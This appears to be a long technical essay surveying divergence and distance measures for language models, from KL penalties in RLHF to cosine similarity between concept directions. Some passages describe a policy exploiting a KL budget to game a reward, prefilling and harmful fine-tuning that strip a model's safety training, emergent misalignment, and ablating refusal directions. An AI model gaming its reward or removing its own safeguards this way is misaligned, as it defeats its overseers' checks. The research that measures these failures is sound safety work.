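The starting model is usually an imitation of people, and it can be close to them in KL while allowing things they would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) base their argument in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on this gap. Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a thousand because it cannot rule the action out. The KL from person to imitator is only 0.001. A policy identical to the imitator has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the person.

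Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable pattern of behaviour and gives simpler patterns more weight. One such pattern is "act like the person until some event E happens, then maximise reward". If E has never happened, no past data can count against this pattern. A policy that switches to it adds a one-off amount to its KL divergence from the imitator, however long it acts afterwards, and that amount depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the reward and the event. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

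No real language model is an ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B. The policy played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's part, and the policy also had to stay close to Mixtral. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward.

With a KL budget of 20 nats for a 256-token transcript, the policy learned to output silence, which led the student to do the same. The first few silences accounted for most of the KL. After them, Mixtral also gave more silence a high probability, so continuing added almost no KL. With a budget of 10 nats, the policy did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5, as judge, rated plain Mixtral's transcripts better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat policy and 85% with the 10-nat policy.

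When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversation but kept the total KL budget fixed, the KL per token fell, but silence did not become less common, and with a budget of 20 nats it became more common. They therefore advise developers to watch the total KL of an episode. The experiment covers one artificial task and a handful of training runs. It supports the idea that a simple, lasting change in a policy can require little KL, but not the theorem's more alarming claim that near-optimal behaviour in general requires little KL.

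They still prefer KL to total variation, because a limit on total variation lets a policy move probability to the actions with the highest reward, even ones that a perfectly trustworthy starting model would never take. A finite KL at least rules out actions to which the starting model gives zero probability. They propose a more pessimistic imitator, though nobody yet knows how to build one at scale. It would give an action only the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and ask for help when the hypotheses disagree.

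### Actions and the states they lead to

Small changes in a policy's actions can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step takes nearly the same actions as the original, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares two policies by their occupancy measures, which describe how often each policy visits each combination of state and action.

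They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(μ‖μ₀) = E[μ/μ₀ − 1],

where μ and μ₀ are the new and original occupancy measures and the average is over μ. KL grows with the logarithm of a probability ratio, while χ² grows with the ratio itself. Best-of-16 and the policy that does something dangerous in one response in six both have a KL of 1.84 nats, but their χ² values are about 7 and 27,000.

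Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy reward has a correlation *r* with the true reward over the states and actions that the original policy visits, and that the new policy visits nothing the original never would. They then prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)],

with both gains in standard deviations under the original policy. If r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the proxy reward has risen by one standard deviation, the true reward has risen by at least half of one. They also show that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can give such a guarantee.

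The table gives the median true reward in the five test environments, using the best penalty strength found for each method. Higher is better.

| Environment | Original policy | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, states and actions | χ², states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
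| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as actions | 16.94 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. For glucose, nearly all of the further improvement came from comparing states, and χ² added little. χ² made a large difference only in the gridworld. For a chatbot that gives one response, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states, and the advantage of χ² was smaller than the variation between KL runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice to matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Picking the best penalty strength required the true reward, which a real developer doesn't have.

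### Where in the response the KL lies

The chain rule also shows which tokens account for a response's KL. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) took harmful answers to 330 harmful requests and computed the KL between safety-trained models and their base models at each token. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the KL was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Safety training had mostly taught the models to begin with a refusal.

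Two tests confirmed that the opening of a response affects whether the rest is harmful. Starting the base Llama's response with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut its rate of harmful output from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though the model had no safety training. The safety-trained models' rate rose from near zero to more than 50% when their responses started with the opening tokens of a harmful answer. After those tokens, they behaved much like their base models.

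This makes the training easy to undo. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. The KL divergence from the original chat model was again largest at the first few tokens.

Newer training methods can spread the KL further into the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes ordinary safety training as shallow, but it trains a model to assess each request before answering, which spreads the KL over the assessment. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports a KL that stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. Much of the KL late in a response may reflect style, however, so a high value there doesn't prove deeper safety. In *EOPSA* (2026), which compared a model with a safer teacher, safety-related tokens made up 29% of the tokens examined and accounted for 48.3% of the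 KL. Function words and other stylistic differences accounted for most of the remaining KL.

### Predicting what a model will forget

The strongest case for KL comes from research on forgetting, in which training on a new task damages older abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning. When the two methods performed similarly on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the model's earlier ability.

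KL explained the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL(before‖after) on the new task only, and it predicted how much a model forgot whichever training method they had used. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). In the language models, R² was 0.71. They compared other measures in the image experiment only:

| Measure of change | R² with forgetting |
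|---|---|
| KL(before‖after) | 0.96 |
| KL(after‖before) | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Activation distances | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weight distances | 0.34–0.58 |

They also manipulated KL directly. In the image task, many different sets of labels counted as fully correct, so they worked out which set would move the network least in KL. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, because the training method stayed the same and only the labels changed.

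KL(before‖after) makes sense here because it is the order suited to finding lost abilities. *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026) uses it for the same reason. The RLHF penalty uses the opposite order, though that order's R² of 0.93 suggests it would have predicted forgetting almost as well in this experiment.

Later tests give less support to the link between KL and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) repeated the comparison on two larger models. Higher KL went with more forgetting on one dataset, but on another the correlation was often negative. Each correlation rests on only six trained models, so these results cast doubt on the link but don't refute it. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that reinforcement learning alone did not prevent forgetting in robot-control models. Preventing it also took a large pretrained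 model and a fine-tuning method that updates only a small set of added weights. The link holds in several settings, but nobody has shown that one curve fits them all.

### Changed answers behind a steady score

Developers of compressed models want them to behave like the originals, but accuracy is a poor test of that. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared quantized language models with their originals on seven benchmarks. Accuracy usually changed by no more than 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

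Flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancelled out. A model's confidence tends to be lower on its wrong answers, so small disturbances change those more often. In a 4-bit version of Llama2-70B, 13.2% of the original's wrong answers on the MMLU knowledge test changed, compared with 5.0% of its right ones. Only some of the changed wrong answers became right, but enough did to keep the score steady. Across compressed models, KL had a rank correlation of 0.981 with the flip rate on MMLU, so it reflected changes that accuracy did not.

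That correlation comes from a single benchmark, and KL is less reliable for comparing values measured on different texts. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, tested 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and measured how often the most likely next token changed. That rate was close to the average total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. It also rose roughly in proportion to √KL, but the multiplier varied fourfold between combinations of model and text.

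The variation comes mainly from averaging KL before taking the square root. Suppose KL is 0.01 at every token of one text, while in another it is 0.16 at one of every 16 tokens and zero elsewhere. Both texts have an average KL of 0.01. But the average of √KL is 0.1 in the first and 0.025 in the second, so we should expect about four times as many changed tokens in the first.

Felicio then compared pairs of compressed models, tested on different models and texts, whose flip rates were at least 10% apart. KL was lower for the model with more changed tokens in 11% of pairs, and total variation was lower for that model in 1%. The ratio for total variation fell below its usual range on computer code for two newer models, so it isn't universal either. Total variation is still the better choice for counting changed decisions. However, KL predicted forgetting better in Shenfeld's experiment and protects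 more strongly against actions that the starting model would never take.

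## Euclidean and cosine distance between activations

Output divergences show how much a model's predictions changed, but not where in the model the change lies. To find that out, researchers usually compare activations, most often with Euclidean or cosine distance. For two activations x and y, the Euclidean distance is

‖x − y‖ = √Σᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where ‖x‖ stands for the length, or norm, of x. The cosine similarity is

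cos(x, y) = Σᵢxᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖‖y‖),

and the cosine distance is 1 minus that. It is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine distance of 0, although their Euclidean distance is 5.

One identity connects the two measures:

‖x − y‖² = (‖x‖ − ‖y‖)² + 2‖x‖‖y‖(1 − cos(x, y)).

The first term depends only on the lengths, and the second is the cosine distance scaled by them. If every vector has length 1, the first term is zero and both measures rank all pairs identically, as *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) points out.

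Activations at one layer often have similar lengths. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured these lengths on 5,918 question–answer pairs and found that, from the fourth layer of Gemma-2-2B onwards, their standard deviation was between 5% and 13% of the mean. If two activations differ in length by 10%, that difference contributes more to the squared Euclidean distance than the angle between them only when their cosine similarity is above about 0.995. Euclidean and cosine distance should therefore mostly agree in such a layer, unless all the activations point in nearly the same direction.

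### Rescaling a coordinate

Cosine similarity can make the same two inputs look almost identical, unrelated or almost opposite in three networks that compute the same function. Suppose a layer gives two inputs the activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights for that coordinate by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. But the activations become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine rises to 99/101, or about 0.98. Rescaling the second coordinate instead gives a cosine of about −0.98 and raises the Euclidean distance from 2 to 20.

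There is the same freedom in choosing the invertible matrix D that Cain applied to a digit classifier. D changes the dot product of x and y to xᵀDᵀDy, so cosine and Euclidean distance both depend on DᵀD, and the network's function doesn't determine which D is right. In a second small image classifier, Cain varied the ratio of D's largest stretch to its smallest. At a ratio of 1, D is a rotation or reflection, apart from overall scale, and the cosines didn't change. When the ratio was 20, about 37% of the images had a new nearest neighbour, although every prediction stayed the same.

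The argument has a precedent in recommender systems. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two learned vectors. Under one common training penalty, each dimension can be rescaled freely, and one extreme scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. Another common penalty fixes the scaling, so the cosines are unique, but they may still be poor measures of similarity.

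Bouhsine replies that the problem comes from the training rather than from cosine. Keeping the vectors at length 1 during training removes the freedom to rescale them. Normalizing them afterwards doesn't help, because an arbitrary scaling has already changed the angles.

### What a transformer's design rules out

The design of language models has an effect similar to keeping their activations at length 1, although they are not trained to do this. A transformer's layers all read from and add to one running activation, the residual stream. Before each read, many current models apply RMSNorm, which divides the activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Multiplying one coordinate by 10 would change the root mean square by a different factor for each token, and no fixed change to the weights could undo that.

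Rotations are still possible because they don't change the root mean square. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to apply a rotation Q. The activation x becomes Qx, the weights W that read it become WQᵀ, and the weights V that write to it become QV. Each layer then reads the same numbers as before and writes a rotated version of its old output. This requires first moving the gains into the neighbouring weights. Sweeney proves that if the gains stay in place and differ between coordinates, the only rotations and reflections still possible are those that reorder coordinates and flip their signs.

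None of these operations changes lengths or angles, so Euclidean and cosine distances stay the same. The rescaling objection is therefore weak for the residual stream. Cain, who experimented on small networks without a residual stream, notes that residual pathways and normalization may restrict the choice of coordinates.

The overall scale of the residual stream is still arbitrary because RMSNorm cancels it. Doubling everything the layers write to the stream would double every Euclidean distance and leave the output essentially unchanged. Euclidean distances from different models are therefore comparable only after each is divided by its model's typical activation length. Inside an attention head, one linear map usually produces the value vectors and another transforms their weighted sum, with no normalization in between, so cosines between value vectors are as arbitrary as those in Cain's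 classifiers.

### A few very large coordinates

Even when the coordinates are fixed, a few of them can determine the result. Two activations of 4,096 numbers each, with unrelated entries of typical size 1, have a cosine close to 0. If the first coordinate is instead 1,000 in one and 1,100 in the other, the cosine rises to 0.996. That coordinate also adds 10,000 to the squared Euclidean distance, while the other 4,095 together add about 8,200.

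Values this extreme occur in real models. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) defines a "massive activation" as a value that exceeds 100 and is at least 1,000 times the median. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces such values in Qwen3-4B to a single layer, where they appear at the first token. That token's activation then keeps nearly the same length and direction through the following layers, whatever the input, so the cosine between two prompts' first-token activations would be near 1 for almost any pair. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single coordinate of the input to one feed-forward block controls whether the massive values appear.

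Owen and colleagues tested whether models depend on these values. Setting them to zero raised the perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 7.3 to more than 18,000, but raised that of Phi-4 only from 6.1 to 6.2. Replacing the values with their averages from other text made no measurable difference to either model. Llama-3.2-3B evidently depends on the large values being present, but only a little on how they vary between inputs. A difference between two inputs in such a coordinate can therefore dominate the Euclidean distance between their activations and have almost no effect on the output.

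Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a similar mismatch in older models. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each coordinate contributed. In one late layer of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. When they removed the coordinate that contributed most in the final layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variation in the old ones. Yet setting that coordinate to zero hardly changed the model's predictions.

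A single coordinate often dominates less than this. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest coordinate accounted for about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% depending on the model.

Large but unimportant changes can also mislead engineers who want to remove layers from a model. They often treat a layer as dispensable if the activations entering and leaving it have high cosine similarity. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) compared this score with the performance lost by removing each layer, across three models and ten tasks. The two were somewhat correlated, but cosine similarity was a misleading measure of a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases, partly because a layer can make large changes along dimensions that don't matter for the task.

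### Centering and standardizing

Centering means subtracting the average activation over a set of inputs. It doesn't change the Euclidean distance between two activations, because the average cancels out, but it can greatly change their cosine. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but centering them by subtracting their average, (10, 0), changes the cosine to −1.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, grouped activations from the small model Pythia-160m into clusters and compared the cluster centres. The average cosine between centres was 0.36 before centering and 0.00 after. An uncentered cosine of 0.36 between two of these centres is therefore not evidence that they share anything specific.

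A shared average also makes cosine depend on text length. Researchers often represent a text by the mean of its token activations. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of what is particular to each token and leaves the shared part, so longer texts have more similar means even when they are unrelated. Mitra and Kumar (2026) derive a formula for this effect in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*. Their simulation used random vectors, not a language model. With its settings, the formula gives an expected cosine of 0.42 between two unrelated 30-token texts and 0.71 between two unrelated 100-token texts.

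This bias may have affected published conclusions. Earlier studies reported that code models represent other programming languages in a Python-like way. Mitra and Kumar repeated this kind of comparison on 164 programming problems with CodeLlama-7B, and differences in token count alone explained 72% of the variation in how close Python seemed to the other languages. When they switched to CKA on matched tokens, which does not average over a text, the association with length changed sign. The languages still had much in common under CKA, but Python was no longer especially close to the others.

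Standardizing centers each coordinate and then divides it by its standard deviation, so unlike centering alone, it changes Euclidean distances as well as cosines. Timkey and van Schijndel found that centering was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also varied widely. Of the four corrections they tried, standardizing best aligned cosines with human judgements of word similarity.

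Brzozowski and Chung object that standardized distances depend on the model's coordinates. A copy of the model with a rotated residual stream would give different distances, even though it computes the same function. Whitening avoids this problem by rescaling the activations along the directions in which they vary, until the variance is the same in every direction. However, it also magnifies directions with very little variance, which may be mostly noise. In Cain's digit classifier, the variances ran from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the smallest direction about 49 times as much as the largest.

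Cosine needs no correction for many models. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested 19 measures on sentence vectors from 19 models. In ten, no coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and the best alternative improved on cosine's correlation with the correct similarity labels by only 0.001 on average. In the other nine, comparing the rank order of the coordinates raised the correlation by 0.053. Removing the few dominant directions restored most of the correlation cosine had lost. The largest coordinate's share of the variance is easy to compute and worth checking before choosing a measure.

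### Distance from harmful training data

A recent safety result depends on whether distance is Euclidean or cosine. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked whether the original model's activations could predict which prompts would lead to these harmful answers.

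They used 12 combinations of six models and four datasets (insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice). They took 2,000 test prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and kept the 822 that a small model answered harmfully when told to be evil, since some requests leave little room for a harmful answer.

For each prompt, they recorded the original model's activation at the last token and measured its cosine distance from the average activation of the training prompts. They then fine-tuned the model and had GPT-5.4 score its answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Finally, they sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and compared each group's distance with its average score.

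Prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over the 12 combinations. Before the harmful fine-tuning, it was −0.07, so the pattern came from the fine-tuning and not from the prompts alone.

The −0.73 figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. Averaging over groups removes much of the variation between individual prompts, and Li and colleagues reported the best layer for each combination, though many other layers gave similar results. In the three advice datasets, nearer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which could itself lead to worse answers. In the insecure-code dataset, there was no strong link between distance and open-endedness.

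With Euclidean distance, the result for Gemma 3 trained on insecure code changed sign, and prompts farther from the training data now seemed to get more harmful answers. At the layer measured, the activations had an average length of about 62,000 and varied widely in length but hardly at all in direction, with cosines between 0.95 and 0.99. Euclidean distance therefore closely tracked length, with a rank correlation of +0.99 across the groups of prompts. Longer activations also went with more harmful answers (+0.75), which made the correlation between Euclidean distance and harmful answers positive too.

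For example, suppose the training average has a length of 50,000. A prompt whose activation has a length of 55,000 and a cosine of 0.95 with the average is a Euclidean distance of about 17,300 from it. A prompt whose activation has a length of 90,000 and a cosine of 0.99 is about 41,100 away, even though its direction is closer to the average's.

The reversal did not occur when Li and colleagues trained the same model on bad medical advice. Longer activations still went with more harmful answers, but they were now closer to the training average (−0.89), so the correlation between distance and harmfulness stayed negative. The identity at the start of this section may explain why. If directions barely vary, lengthening an activation moves it towards the average when the average is longer, and away from it when the average is shorter. The medical average may have been longer than most of the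 test activations. Either way, Euclidean distance still mostly tracked length, so its agreement with cosine here does little to confirm the result. The link between length and harmfulness remains unexplained.

Cosine distance can also fail to predict changes in harmfulness. Li and colleagues took eight standard questions and either added random tokens to the end or paraphrased them. The added tokens barely affected a question's meaning, but they made its average harmfulness score vary by 52 to 74 points, depending on the model. In the three fine-tuned models tested, cosine distance from the training data predicted almost none of the variation in scores, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.06 for added tokens and between −0.23 and +0.07 for paraphrases.

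Position along a direction worked better than distance. Li and colleagues fitted a regression on the 822 earlier prompts to find the direction in the original model's activations, measured from the training average, that best predicted harmfulness. Positions along this direction correlated with the changes in score at +0.53 to +0.75 for added tokens and +0.33 to +0.42 for paraphrases. Distance cannot distinguish two versions of a question that are equally far from the training average but on different sides of it.

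## Cosine similarity between concept directions

The direction that Li and colleagues fitted to harmfulness scores is a concept direction, a vector in activation space that researchers associate with a property such as refusal, truthfulness or anger. Researchers often compare two such directions by their cosine similarity. Two inferences they tend to draw from it can be wrong: that the model uses one mechanism for both if the cosine is high, and that it uses independent mechanisms if the cosine is near zero.

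### How researchers extract a direction

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to take a difference of means. For refusal, researchers average a layer's activations over harmful requests, which the model tends to refuse, and subtract the average over harmless ones. They can also train a linear probe to tell the two groups apart and use its weights as the direction. A third method is to start from a random vector and adjust it by gradient descent until adding it to the activations has the effect they want.

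These methods can give quite different directions for the same concept. Suppose the difference of means between two groups is (1, 3), and that within each group the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 100. The best linear probe gives less weight to the noisy second coordinate by dividing each coordinate of this difference by its variance, which results in (1, 0.03). The cosine between the two directions is only 0.34.

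*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that probe weights and differences of means are different kinds of object. If we stretched one coordinate tenfold, the difference of means would grow tenfold in that coordinate, while the probe's weight on it would have to shrink tenfold to give the same scores. A cosine between the two is therefore meaningful only if angles in activation space are meaningful. Their dot product does not need this assumption. It is the change in the probe's score when the difference of means is added to an activation.

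Even a single method can produce several directions. Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built them from seven types of prompt. Vectors for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well.

### What counts as a high or low cosine

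Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along an axis, the cosine equals a single coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's *d* coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. With 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.05 is about three standard deviations from zero.

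Random vectors are too easy a baseline to beat, because directions estimated from real activations aren't spread evenly over the space. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that their activations from Llama-3.3-70B had 8,192 coordinates but an effective dimension below 100. With an effective dimension of 100, the cosines between difference vectors for arbitrary groups of texts would have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Shuffling the labels and repeating the extraction gives a fairer baseline.

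The highest cosine one can expect between two estimates of the same concept direction is usually below 1, because the estimate changes with the data. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, measured this in Moshi, a speech model. Kuli computed each emotion's direction twice, from separate halves of the ten speakers, by subtracting the average activation on neutral recordings from the average on emotional ones. The two "angry" directions had a cosine of 0.65, while "angry" and "surprise" directions, also from separate speakers, had a cosine of 0.60. Although 0.60 is a moderate cosine, "surprise" was therefore nearly as close to "angry" as the two "angry" directions were to each other.

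Sadness was much more distinct, with a cosine to itself 0.58 higher than to any other emotion, and it was the only one of the four emotions that steering fully reproduced. When Kuli added the "angry" or "surprise" direction, a classifier judged the resulting speech more likely to be happy than to be the intended emotion. Yet a probe on Moshi's activations could tell angry, happy and surprised recordings apart 68% of the time, against 33% by chance. The activations contained the information needed to distinguish these emotions, but the differences of means mostly captured what the emotions had in common.

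Kuli's experiment also shows that shared source material can inflate the cosine between two directions. When all ten speakers contributed to every direction, the cosines between emotion directions were higher, and about a third of the apparent similarity came from the shared voices. Shared topics, text lengths or prompt formats could have the same effect in language models.

Using the same comparison group for two concept directions can also inflate their cosine similarity. Suppose the average activations for two concepts and for neutral text are three perpendicular vectors of equal length. The cosine between the two concept averages is 0, but after we subtract the neutral average from both, the cosine between the resulting directions is 0.5.

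### Low cosines between related directions

Two steering vectors can have a cosine similarity of zero and still produce the same behaviour, because much of what a steering vector contains may have no effect on the model. Suppose a vector *v* produces some behaviour, and *u* is a perpendicular vector of the same length that has no effect. Then *v* + *u* and *v* − *u* both produce the behaviour, but the cosine between them is zero. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result in two language models and five traits, where adding perpendicular components to steering vectors left their effect on behaviour essentially the same.

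Similarly, two probes can share a direction and still have low cosine similarity. Let *g* be a general truth direction, and let *a* and *b* be directions specific to two datasets, where all three are mutually perpendicular unit vectors. If one probe learns *g* + 3*a* and another learns *g* + 3*b*, their cosine similarity is only 0.1.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise five kinds of truth, including facts about the world, logical inferences and facts within fiction. Most of these probes worked well on one another's data, but they did little better than chance at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including the sycophantic lies, so there was a general direction that the separate probes had not found. Adding such a general direction to the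 activations slightly worsened the model's answers, so the model may not rely on it.

Plain cosine also gives equal weight to coordinates that hardly vary, where a probe's weights have almost no effect on its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data:

cos_Σ(w, w′) = wᵀΣw′ / √(wᵀΣw · w′ᵀΣw′).

The cosine between two probes, weighted by the covariance of the activations in a dataset, equals the correlation between the probes' scores on that dataset. For example, suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. The probes (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a plain cosine of −0.6, which suggests that their scores move in opposite directions. Their weighted cosine is 0.92, because both scores depend mostly on the first coordinate.

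The weighted cosine between a probe and a second probe trained on the test dataset predicted the first probe's performance on that dataset with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for plain cosine. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) extended the test to three models and 24 datasets. The weighted version's R² stayed above 0.93, while plain cosine's fell as low as 0.06. The method needs labelled examples from the new dataset to train the reference probe, so it is better suited to explaining why a probe transfers than to forecasting transfer to unlabelled data. Its R² also drops to 0.79 when the reference is a difference of means.

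### Orthogonal directions can affect each other

Ablating a direction means subtracting from each activation its component along that direction. If *r* and *v* are perpendicular, ablating *v* leaves the component along *r* exactly as it was:

rᵀ(x − vvᵀx) = rᵀx,

where *v* has length 1. Researchers have taken this as a sign that perpendicular directions are causally independent. But the equation covers only the layer where the ablation happens. If the next layer reads the component along *v* and writes a multiple of it along *r*, removing *v* also reduces *r* from that layer onwards.

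Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether perpendicular directions are independent in practice. They took a difference-of-means direction for refusal and used gradient descent to find a second refusal direction perpendicular to it. They then ablated one direction at a time and measured the cosine between the other direction and the model's activations at every layer, using the last token of 128 prompts. Ablating either direction changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers, so the two were not independent even though the cosine between them was zero.

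They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it over a set of layers if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the other and the activations unchanged at each of those layers. They added a penalty for such changes to their search and found a refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B that met the criterion closely with respect to the difference-of-means direction, as ablating either barely affected the other. They then found several more directions that were approximately independent of one another.

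Meeting this criterion is better evidence of independence than a perpendicular angle, because it includes the effects of the intervening layers. The result still depends on the prompts and token position tested. Two directions that meet the criterion could also feed into the same later computation, since the criterion concerns how strongly each direction appears, not how the model combines them.

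Cosine also introduces a small distortion. If an activation has a cosine of 0.3 with *v*, ablating *v* shortens the activation by about 5%. Its cosine with every direction perpendicular to *v* then rises by about 5%, even though its components along those directions have not changed.

### The causal inner product

Another approach is to redefine "perpendicular" so that it corresponds to independence. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) tried this for the last step of a language model in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. At that step, the model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ for each word in its vocabulary, and the word's logit is the dot product λᵀγ. As with Cain's classifiers, many choices of these vectors give the same output, so the ordinary angles between them may not mean anything.

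Park and colleagues define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. A causal inner product is any replacement for the dot product that gives zero for every pair of separable concepts.

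To calculate one, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Learning that a random word is French, for instance, should reveal almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They also assume that a causal inner product exists and that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the space. These assumptions still leave one free number for each dimension. Park and colleagues had no principle for choosing these numbers, so they set them all to 1, which gives

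⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors.

Under this formula, most pairs of the 27 concepts tested in LLaMA-2-7B were close to perpendicular. The exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as different verb forms or pairs of languages. Adding the male-to-female direction to the text vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the odds of "King" against "king".

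*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* disputes what the near-perpendicular angles show. Following a later paper by Park and others, it applies the same transformation to Gemma-2B and finds that the directions for joy and sadness are nearly perpendicular, though one would expect them to be opposite. Random lists of words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus" also give nearly perpendicular directions, as do word vectors from an untrained model. Dividing out the covariance pushes the word vectors apart, and in a space with thousands of dimensions most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular anyway.

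Park's "King" result doesn't resolve this objection. Logits are linear in the text vector, so the change in the log-odds of "King" against "king" is the causal inner product between the gender direction and the difference between those two words. If the inner product is near zero, the odds can't change much. Perpendicularity in this sense has a precise effect on the output, but it is too common to show that the model has learned to separate two concepts.

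The method also applies only to concepts that pairs of single words can express, which excludes sycophancy and probably refusal, and Park and colleagues do not apply it to intermediate layers. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that a space with *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually perpendicular directions. If a model represents more independent concepts than that, some of their directions must overlap under any inner product, so a non-zero cosine doesn't prove that two concepts are related.

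### High cosines and different effects

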